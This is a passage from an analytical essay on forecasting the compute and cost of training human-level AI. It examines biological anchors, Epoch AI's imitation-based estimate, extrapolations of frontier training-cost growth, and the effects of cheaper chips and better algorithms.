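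*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that Davidson set his training requirement by the same method as Cotra, so the figure of 10³⁶ is not independent evidence. If the brain is a poor guide, both estimates are unreliable. In his summary of his results, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson calls his median "pretty large" and also shows what would follow from a requirement of about 10³¹.

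### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published an estimate of how much training a language model would need before a judge could no longer tell its scientific papers from those of human scientists. The reasoning is that a model whose work is indistinguishable from an expert's must be as good as the expert. The estimate does not rely on any comparison with the brain.

The method starts from the Chinchilla scaling law:

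L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because human writing is never fully predictable. The excess, L − E, is the average amount of evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text. A judge who starts out undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence. The number of tokens such a judge must read is therefore:

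tokens = 2.2 ÷ (L − E)

Epoch AI's central guess, based on a poll of its staff, is that a human judge needs 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge to tell a model's text from a person's. The same poll suggested that a transformative model would have to fool a human judge for somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000. At that middle value, a perfect judge would need about 400 tokens, so training must bring the excess loss down to 0.0055.

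With Epoch AI's values for the scaling law, a run of F FLOP can reduce excess loss to about 716 × (F/6)^−0.154 at best. Solving for F gives roughly 10³⁴ FLOP, which would cost about 90 years of world output at 2026 prices.

Epoch AI considers this a soft upper bound, because a model may be able to do valuable research long before it can imitate a scientist perfectly. It therefore moves its estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time, by multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by five-sevenths. This lowers the result to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which would cost 23% of world output. The calculation uses only the middle value of each input, while Epoch AI uses wide distributions. All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2023.

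Because the exponent is small, the training requirement rises by about 6.5 orders of magnitude if the model has to fool the judge for ten times as many tokens. The unadjusted requirement is 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2,000 tokens, which would cost $3 billion, and 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP at 222,000 tokens, which is close to Cotra's evolution anchor. Whether the run is affordable can therefore depend on a poll about how long a judge should hesitate.

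Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, found that adjusting the two polled inputs in ways it considered reasonable delayed the forecast arrival of transformative AI by decades. It also reports that Epoch AI later found inconsistencies in the DeepMind data behind the scaling law. The law describes internet text, and nobody knows whether it holds for scientific writing at a scale millions of times larger.

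### The pessimistic case

With 2020 algorithms, these estimates support the claim that the run would cost a large share of world output, and even suggest that it is too weak. Only one of Cotra's anchors, the lifetime anchor, has a median under the 1% threshold, and she gave it a probability of 5%. On her central values and Davidson's, the run would have cost more than the world could afford.

The training run could also cost more than the formula gives, even without counting the rest of the research programme. Davidson leaves out data and training environments, which could be expensive if a model has to practise in detailed simulations. Cotra notes that simulating the DNA of early animals, if the evolution anchor included it, might take more compute than simulating their nervous systems.

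Time could also limit training. If each example requires a year of experience, a model learning at human speed would take too long to train, so Cotra expected that long-horizon training would require a model to run thousands of times per second. That is possible in a simulation, but not when the model has to wait for a patient to recover or a crop to grow.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives one of the most pessimistic estimates, a 0.4% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten steps that would all have to happen by 2043, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiply the results.

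Most of the paper's argument concerns obstacles other than the cost of a training run. The least likely step, at 16%, is that running the AI will cost less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work. Other steps include inventing AI that learns faster than people do, building cheap robots and avoiding a war that disrupts chip production. Even if training were cheap, any of these steps could still fail.

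Multiplying many probabilities also makes the result sensitive to small changes in judgement. Ten steps with a typical probability of 58% give a combined probability of 0.4%, while ten steps at 80% give 11%. The later steps are hard to estimate because each estimate must assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. If human-level algorithms already worked, for example, there would be much stronger reasons to build chip factories.

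### Training cost and running cost

The cost of running a model depends on how much computation it does per second, and not directly on how much its training took. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the estimates of brain computation imply these costs:

| FLOP per second of human-equivalent work | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Dewey's range) | $0.04 |
| 10¹⁵ (Cotra's estimate for the brain) | $3.60 |
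| 10¹⁶ (Cotra's estimate for the model) | $36 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of Dewey's range) | $360 |

Chips commonly run at lower utilisation when serving a model than when training it, which would raise the cost. The $25 limit falls inside the range, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right to treat running costs as a serious question. But a factor of ten in running costs is much easier to overcome than the factor of a million or more between some training estimates and what anyone could pay.

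A developer pays the training cost once, however much people use the model. If a $1 trillion run produced a model that then did 100 billion hours of work, equal to 50 million people working full time for a year, training would add $10 to the cost of each hour.

Running a human-level system could cost a large share of world output even if training it didn't. A billion copies, each working 2,000 hours a year at $36 an hour, would cost $72 trillion a year, or 56% of 2026 output. Customers would pay this only if the work were worth more to them, so high spending would reflect how useful the system was. Developers, however, have to pay for an expensive training run before they know whether it will work.

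### Whether the brain measures what training needs

We can roughly estimate the size of a system that can do human-level thinking from the computation in a brain, but not how much computation it takes to find that system. Cotra's estimates range from the computation in one childhood to that in all of animal evolution, mainly for this reason.

The calculation also magnifies errors about the brain itself. In Cotra's neural-network anchors, a larger model does more computation per example and also needs more examples, so a tenfold error in brain size changes F nearly a hundredfold. Dewey's range for brain computation spans four orders of magnitude, which becomes seven or eight in F.

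There are biological arguments for and against needing a model as large as the brain. Dewey points out that the genome, at 750 million bytes, is far too small to specify a separate setting for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections. Evolution therefore can't have tuned them individually, and a much smaller model might perform as well. On the other hand, every neuron uses energy, so natural selection would have favored brains that got as much as possible out of each one.

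Results from machine learning are evidence that the evolution anchor, the highest one, is too high. Cotra notes that training AlphaStar took less computation than she assigns to one second of animal evolution. If evolution were a good guide, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the simplest animals with neurons. This is one reason she gave a 90% probability that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough.

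The anchors also assume that AI will be built by scaling up the neural networks of 2020. Holden Karnofsky, who defends Cotra's framework on his blog Cold Takes, accepts that AI "almost certainly won't be" developed this way. The estimates would be too high if better methods were found, and too low if scaled-up 2020 methods could never reach human level.

### Whether one huge run is necessary

Estimates with the longest horizons assume that a model must practise long tasks from beginning to end. Dewey suggests instead that a model that matches one second of human thought could repeat that step, as people seem to do when they reason or plan. According to Cotra, developers could also shorten the horizon by splitting long tasks into shorter ones, rewarding progress along the way, or training mainly on short tasks and hoping that the skills carry over. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat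 strong players after training with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around twenty minutes.

The mix of short and long tasks can greatly change the cost of training. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed fraction of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the rest goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on, up to tasks that take 32 years. Raising that fraction from 20% to 80% shortens the effective horizon from 4.4 years to 15 minutes and makes training about 150,000 times cheaper.

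Astral Codex Ten argues that AI is unlikely to need horizons of years, since people can divide most long projects into parts that take less than a year. It also rules out horizons of seconds, because models can already do tasks of that length and are not yet human-level. The second argument is weaker because it confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each lesson in training. If models trained mostly on short-horizon problems can do tasks that take hours, that is evidence for the anchors that imply cheaper training.

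A developer might also be able to train many specialised models instead of one general model, since Davidson's definition of AGI allows many specialised systems working together. A hundred models that each took 10²⁷ FLOP would cost $100 billion in total, or 0.08% of world output. This would work only if the models together covered nearly all cognitive work, including problems that no one had trained them for.

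### What "human-level" has to mean

Cotra and Davidson estimate the cost of training different systems. Cotra's is a model that could transform the economy, which it might do without matching people at everything, while Davidson's can do almost every cognitive task. Davidson's estimates for a system that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and one that can do practically all of them differ by four orders of magnitude, and he considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight plausible. At 2026 prices and with 2020 algorithms, the first system would cost 78% of a year's world output and the second would cost 7,800 years of it.

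Epoch AI's test is too strict because a model could make important discoveries while writing in a style that any judge would recognise. It is also too easy, because a model could write convincing papers without being able to run a laboratory. Davidson's definition is the closest match for AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, which favours the higher estimates. A developer that only wanted AI to speed up its own research would need less compute.

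The assumptions differ enormously in how much they can change the result:

| Assumption | Alternatives | Effect on the share, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| World output | Market rates or purchasing power parity | 0.2 |
| Price of computation | 5 × 10¹⁷ or 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar | 0.6 |
| Scope of the cost | Final run or whole research programme | 1 |
| Ability | 20% or practically all cognitive tasks (Davidson) | 4, with a range of 1 to 8 |
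| Effective horizon | Half a minute or a year (Cotra) | 6 |
| Brain computation | 10¹³ or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 7 to 8 |
| Test of imitation | 2,000 or 222,000 tokens (Epoch AI, unadjusted) | 13 |
| Choice of anchor | Lifetime or evolution (Cotra) | 13 |

These effects overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the uncertainty.

The third premise, that prices and algorithms come from the same date, is easy to violate by accident. Dividing Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP by the 2026 price combines 2020 algorithms with newer, cheaper chips. Using 2020 prices and world output as well, the run would have cost about 116,000 years of world output instead of 7,800. With 2026 algorithms, F would be lower. In Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper after 2020 until a developer can afford the run.

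## Projections of training costs from past growth

A second argument that training runs could become very expensive doesn't require an estimate of F, the training requirement. Forecasters extend the past growth in the cost of the largest runs to work out when a single run would cost as much as a whole economy produces in a year. They know the cost and its past growth far better than anyone knows what a human-level AI requires, but they have to assume that the growth continues.

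### How long until a run costs 1% of world output

Suppose the largest run costs C dollars today and that this cost grows by a factor of g a year, while world output Y grows by a factor of h. After t years the run costs C × gᵗ and output is Y × hᵗ. The run takes a share s of output when:

C × gᵗ = s × Y × hᵗ

Dividing both sides by C × hᵗ and taking logarithms gives:

t = ln(sY/C) ÷ ln(g/h)

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that training costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The IMF's April forecasts imply that world output in dollars grows by a little under 5% a year, so h is about 1.05. If costs kept growing at that 2.4-fold rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to 1% of world output in about 9 years (sY/C is 1,280, so t is 7.15 ÷ 0.83), and to all of world output in about 14 years.

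The second growth rate below is the 3.5-fold a year on Epoch AI's dashboard, and the second starting cost is that of Grok 4, the most expensive run with a public estimate:

| Cost today | Growth per year | Years to 1% of output | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2.4-fold | 8.7 | 14.2 |
| $1 billion | 3.5-fold | 5.9 | 9.8 |
| $490 million | 2.4-fold | 9.5 | 15 |
| $490 million | 3.5-fold | 6.5 | 10 |

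Grok 4 came out in mid-2025, so the last two rows put the 1% run at the end of 2034 or the start of 2032.

The starting cost has little effect on the projected dates because only its logarithm enters the formula. Multiplying it by ten, to cover a whole research programme instead of the final runs, brings each date forward by 2.8 years at the slower growth rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. The growth rate matters more. Cottier's team gives a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9 times a year for its growth estimate, and the time from Grok 4 to the 1% run falls from 12 years at the low end of that range to under 8 at the high end.

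Published growth rates differ by more than that range. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covered 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that training costs grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or 3.2-fold, a year. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* showed the cost of the largest models doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. The samples and periods differ, and none of these rates is clearly the right one to extend.

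### The largest run and the current pace

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, still the largest known at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4-fold a year, which agrees with the separate estimate of 3.5-fold.

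Since Grok 4, however, the cost of the most expensive publicly known training run has barely risen. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, shows that as of July 2026 the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. If the trends had continued from Grok 4, the largest run by the end of 2026 would have taken about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost $2.8 billion.

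A billion-dollar training run may exist without outsiders knowing its size. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs took the same share of that spending as in 2024, they would cost $3.4 billion in total. The share may well have changed, but a billion-dollar run would no longer strain OpenAI's budget.

Developers also have reasons to spend the money elsewhere. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI believes OpenAI prioritized post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, because extra compute improved the model more there. OpenAI could not quickly scale those stages to the size of GPT-4.5's run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*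 adds that in the main stage of training, xAI used more data for Grok 4 than had been used for any earlier model, but that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was close to $40 billion on an annual basis. If it kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 1% of world output in 2.6 years. This spending includes the compute used to serve customers, and no company has ever sustained such growth from so high a base. Still, if extended, the trend in company budgets would reach 1% several years before the trend in single training runs.

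### OpenAI's 2018 trend and two readings of it

Most of the older projections go back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI estimated the compute used to train well-known models, from the image-recognition model AlexNet (2012) to DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero (2017). Where a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations in the model. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming they ran at a third of their top speed. It aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

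The compute used in the largest runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, which is 11.5-fold growth a year. Better chips explained part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. OpenAI thought the growth could last several more years. The hardware for the largest runs had a purchase price in only the single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

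*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the growth in AI computing could continue before it became unaffordable. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including experiments, and assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest project would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey set the spending limit at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach that limit in five to six years. A technology company with $20 billion to spend could keep up for only about four years, and special chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years.

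No project came near these sums. GPT-4 appeared almost five years later, and developing it cost an estimated $140–190 million in total, about a thousandth of Carey's ceiling. Carey had presented the dates as upper bounds and acknowledged that growth might stop sooner.

Carey also calculated when the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, the median of the brain estimates Carey used, the simulation takes about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's training run. On the 2018 trend, a project of that size would have arrived in late 2021 and cost between $5 billion and $18 billion. Grok 4 came almost four years later, and the whole project cost about $5 billion, near the low end of that range, assuming the total was ten times the cost of the final runs. Carey's comparison with an adult mind assumed an algorithm that learns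 as efficiently as a person, which Grok 4 did not have.

In December 2018, Garfinkel drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. If compute had grown faster than people thought, each unit of compute had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Garfinkel pointed out that in other sciences, observers usually treat fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more without finding new drugs any faster.

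### A run as expensive as the US economy

By the time Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, returned to the question for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group in Washington, they could price the trend at Google's cloud rates. On the trend line, the largest run at the end of 2021 would cost over $450 million. They compared later points on the line with large public projects:

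| Benchmark | Cost | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo programme, one year | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | all of it | June 2026 |

With C at $450 million, g at 11.5, h at 1.03 and US GDP at about $23 trillion, the formula gives t as 4.5 years from the end of 2021, which matches the last date. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the crossing would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The Apollo figure is based on 2.2% of GDP a year, whereas Carey put NASA's peak at about 0.5%, but because projected costs grow so fast, this fourfold difference changes the date by only seven months.

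June 2026 has passed, and no known training run has cost even as much as the fusion laboratory. The record cost reached $450 million only with Grok 4, more than three years later than the trend line projected. Lohn and Musser had expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

The 3.4-month doubling had almost certainly slowed before GPT-3, though they described it as more or less uninterrupted up to that point. GPT-3 took less than a fifth of the compute their trend line predicted for its release date. It also took only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had almost three years earlier, whereas doubling every 3.4 months would have meant several hundred times as much.

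### Forecasts from 2023 and 2024

Later projections used slower growth. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports a 2023 warning by Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing, that the hardware cost of training one model could in theory pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. US GDP is roughly a quarter of world output. Starting from Grok 4, the formula implies that training cost would pass US GDP in 2034 if it grows 3.5-fold a year, and in late 2038 if it grows 2.4-fold. If hardware cost means the purchase price of the cluster, which for GPT-4 was twenty times the amortised cost, the slower rate also gives about 2035. Heim's date is therefore still a reasonable projection of the trend.

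In April 2024, Epoch AI's median projection was that a training run would cost $140 billion by 2030. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that this was "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* started from the 2023 models, applied the growth rate of Cottier and colleagues, and got $60 billion for 2030 and nearly $6 trillion for 2035. Starting from Grok 4, costs would have to grow 3.1-fold a year to reach $140 billion by mid-2030, and 2.6-fold a year to reach $60 billion. Both rates are within the published range, but neither forecast would be met if the record cost stopped rising for a long time.

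The choice of starting point can badly distort such calculations. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, describes training costs as rising from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024, or 5.7-fold a year. But AlphaGo Zero's final run, also from 2017, cost around $3 million by Carey's estimate, and starting there gives growth of 1.8-fold a year. Cottier's team avoided this problem by fitting a line through many of the largest models of each period.

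The same team expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If Grok 4's cost had been on the trend line, the record would have passed $1 billion in spring 2026 at the team's growth rate. No public estimate confirms that a run has cost that much, but given OpenAI's budget, the forecast is likely right or very nearly right.

Dario Amodei's forecasts were much more aggressive. In August 2023 he suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024, and that a $10 billion model might appear by 2025. On the podcast *In Good Company* in 2024, he expected costs of $10 billion or even $100 billion within about three years. His company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train in 2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained around the end of that year, could have cost over $1 billion only at the top of Epoch AI's estimated range. A $10 billion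 run in 2025 would have cost more than OpenAI's entire projected research compute for the year, and twenty times as much as Grok 4. A $100 billion run would cost twice OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

The forecasts look more accurate as forecasts of what a cluster costs to buy. Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* argues that the purchase cost is the one that matters, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for only three months. If Grok 4's run lasted 100 days, it used about 100,000 chips, worth $3 billion at $30,000 each. By 2026, one Anthropic–Amazon site in Indiana had capital costs of about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI.

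*Situational Awareness* forecasts that compute will keep growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.2-fold. This has held up well for the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3-fold a year. Developers have built the clusters roughly on schedule, but they are not publicly known to have used a whole cluster for a single record training run.

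### Whether the trend had to slow

Carey, World Commerce Review, and Lohn and Musser used their projections to argue that training costs could not keep growing at the same rate. If they did, a run would soon cost more than anyone could pay, so growth had to slow before then. This reasoning is sound unless world output starts to grow as fast as training costs. Carey allowed for that case, which would require an economic transformation, presumably caused by AI.

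But the argument establishes only the latest date by which growth must slow. The 2018 trend ended while the largest runs still cost millions of dollars, so the size of the economy cannot have stopped it. It more likely ended because much of the early growth could happen only once. According to OpenAI, researchers rarely used graphics chips before 2012, typically used one to eight of them until 2014, and used 10 to 100 for large results by 2016. They were moving their work onto hardware that other industries already bought in bulk. Another source of growth may also run out. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that runs could stop getting longer around 2027.

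A slower trend can also continue for a long time. Lohn and Musser concluded that future progress would come more from better algorithms than from more compute, and advised governments to invest in talented researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. Training compute kept growing fivefold a year, which is less than half the old rate but still multiplies compute by about 3,000 in five years.

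AI progress did not slow along with the growth in compute either, although Garfinkel had expected it to. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

For the cost of human-level AI, the trend matters only up to the date when a developer succeeds. If the record grows steadily from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest run in the middle of each year would cost:

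| Year | At 2.4-fold a year | Share of that year's output | At 3.5-fold a year | Share of that year's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $7 billion | 0.005% | $21 billion | 0.015% |
| 2030 | $39 billion | 0.025% | $257 billion | 0.17% |
| 2032 | $225 billion | 0.13% | $3.2 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2035 | $3.1 trillion | 1.6% | $135 trillion | 68% |

If a developer reached human-level AI by 2030 with a training run whose cost followed either trend, the run would cost less than 0.2% of world output. For it to cost more than 1%, human-level AI would have to come later, and investors would have to keep funding ever larger runs until then. They would want good results along the way. Heim told Meyer that a model would have to be quite capable to justify spending 1% of GDP on training it.

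*Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's growth would take until about 2050. If spending on the largest run levelled off in mid-2029, that run would cost about $16 billion on the slower trend and $74 billion on the faster one, or at most 0.05% of world output.

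## How better algorithms and chips change the estimate

Cotra's and Davidson's training requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, and algorithms have improved since then while computation has become cheaper. Let m be the factor by which the FLOP that a dollar buys grow each year, and n the factor by which better methods reduce the FLOP needed for a fixed ability. If training to that ability costs C₀ today, then after t years it costs:

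cost = C₀ ÷ (mᵗ × nᵗ)

Outsiders know m fairly well. Estimates of n differ so much that over six years they change the cost by a factor of thousands.

### Cheaper computation

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars. It covers 24 kinds of chip. The trend gives an m of 1.49, with a 90% range of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

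Three years is a short period for measuring such uneven progress, but longer comparisons give similar rates. Nvidia's GB300, which started selling in 2025, costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is also a 1.49-fold increase a year. The rise from Dewey's 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 to roughly 10¹⁸ in 2026 is a 1.47-fold increase a year.

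These figures use the chips' top speeds and leave out the rest of the server, so real training costs may fall faster or more slowly. They also price Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives almost six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, which equals more than four years of average progress. An outside customer would not get the TPU at that price.

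### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

If a lab could match last year's model with a third of the compute, n would be 3. Researchers mostly estimate n from published models. They can pick a level of ability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell, or they can fit an equation that relates ability to compute and release date across many models.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the results. Ho and colleagues found a threefold saving a year in 2024 and a sixfold saving in 2025, while Scher's median in 2025 was sixteenfold. The article's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

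Both approaches are fragile. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹² (about 240 million) a year. The fitted equations give less erratic results, but they usually assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of the estimates.

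Comparing two models gives a rough lower limit for the combined savings. GPT-4's final run would have cost about $78 million at 2022 rental prices, and DeepSeek-V3's cost $5.6 million a little over two years later. If V3 was at least as capable as GPT-4, m × n was about 3 or more. However, DeepSeek could learn from what earlier developers had published.

Distillation cuts training compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, even though the large model had to be trained first. The first developer to reach a new ability cannot save money this way, so the fastest measured rates of algorithmic progress are probably too high for a first human-level model.

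### Whether the gains appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the innovations behind the measured gains. They trained small language models, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold saving over the LSTM, the standard design before today's Transformer, compared with the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying the separate savings. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023.

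The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the most important savings grow with the size of the run. Suppose the excess loss falls as C^(−α) with the old design and as C^(−β) with the new one, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the new design cuts the compute:

saving ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

Epoch AI estimates that switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. On those figures, the saving grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. For a typical large training run in 2023, extrapolation gives a 3,360-fold saving from all the innovations combined, or 2.1-fold a year. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88% of that saving on a logarithmic scale.

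This extrapolation extends from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to the 2023 run, which was around 100,000 times larger. The experiments also did not include reinforcement learning or directly test better data.

If the finding is right, a very large run would get the full benefit of any method that works better at scale, which would lower the cost of human-level AI. But Transformers were already standard in 2020, so Cotra's and Davidson's requirements include the saving from them, and subtracting it again would count it twice. Without it, the reconstruction leaves only about a tenfold saving for the whole period up to 2023.

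Measured progress can be fast or zero depending on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so that comparison shows no growth.

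Better data is the main rival explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. On ten fairly easy tests, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. Together, data and design reduced the compute needed 1.57-fold a year. Grok 4's training run used 50 million times as much compute as their largest. Patel and Han think that in large models careful data selection may matter less and design may matter more, because many innovations make large runs possible.

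Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that some of the measured saving comes from training models on the skills that researchers test. Newer models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 have trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's older Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages. That part of the saving may not carry over to abilities for which no such training material exists.

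### Signs of faster progress in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss (prediction error after the main stage of training) of 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. More compute, better methods or both could have caused this. A less dramatic explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

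METR found a smaller acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company's models have recently improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit later. Such a one-off gain would raise n for a while without setting a new long-term rate.

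### How quickly the cost falls

If a run costs all of a year's world output today, the time until it costs a share s is:

t = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(m × n)

The slow pair of rates below uses the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and algorithms. The fast pair uses the high end for chips and the best guess for algorithms.

| Rates | m | n | Years to 1% | Years to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.49 | 1 | 11.5 | 23 |
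| Slow | 1.36 | 2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Middle | 1.49 | 3 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Fast | 1.66 | 10 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The calculation holds world output fixed. Real growth of 3% a year would shorten the slow case by less than four months.

Six years have already passed since 2020. Applying them to the original training requirements, at the 2026 price of 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, gives these costs compared with a year's world output:

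| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ (Cotra, seconds to minutes) | 0.12% | 0.01% | 0.000008% |
| 3 × 10³⁴ (Cotra, hours to days) | 3.7 times | 32% | 0.02% |
| 10³⁶ (Davidson) | 120 times | 11 times | 0.8% |
| 10³⁸ (Cotra, months to years) | 12,000 times | 1,100 times | 78% |
| 10⁴¹ (Cotra, evolution) | 12 million times | 1.1 million times | 780 times |

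Even Davidson's requirement drops below the 1% threshold with tenfold progress, but with twofold progress it remains far more than anyone could pay. A sustained tenfold rate is hard to believe for algorithms alone, since it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and Epoch AI notes that the two designs don't look that different. Better data would have to explain much of the gap. A rate close to the middle column's seems safer for a first human-level model, which can't learn from a stronger one.

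### Why developers still spend more

Developers have kept spending more on larger runs instead of using these savings to make the same models more cheaply. Epoch AI measured fivefold annual growth in training compute. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, meaning that it would need 15 times as much compute to get the same gain without better algorithms.

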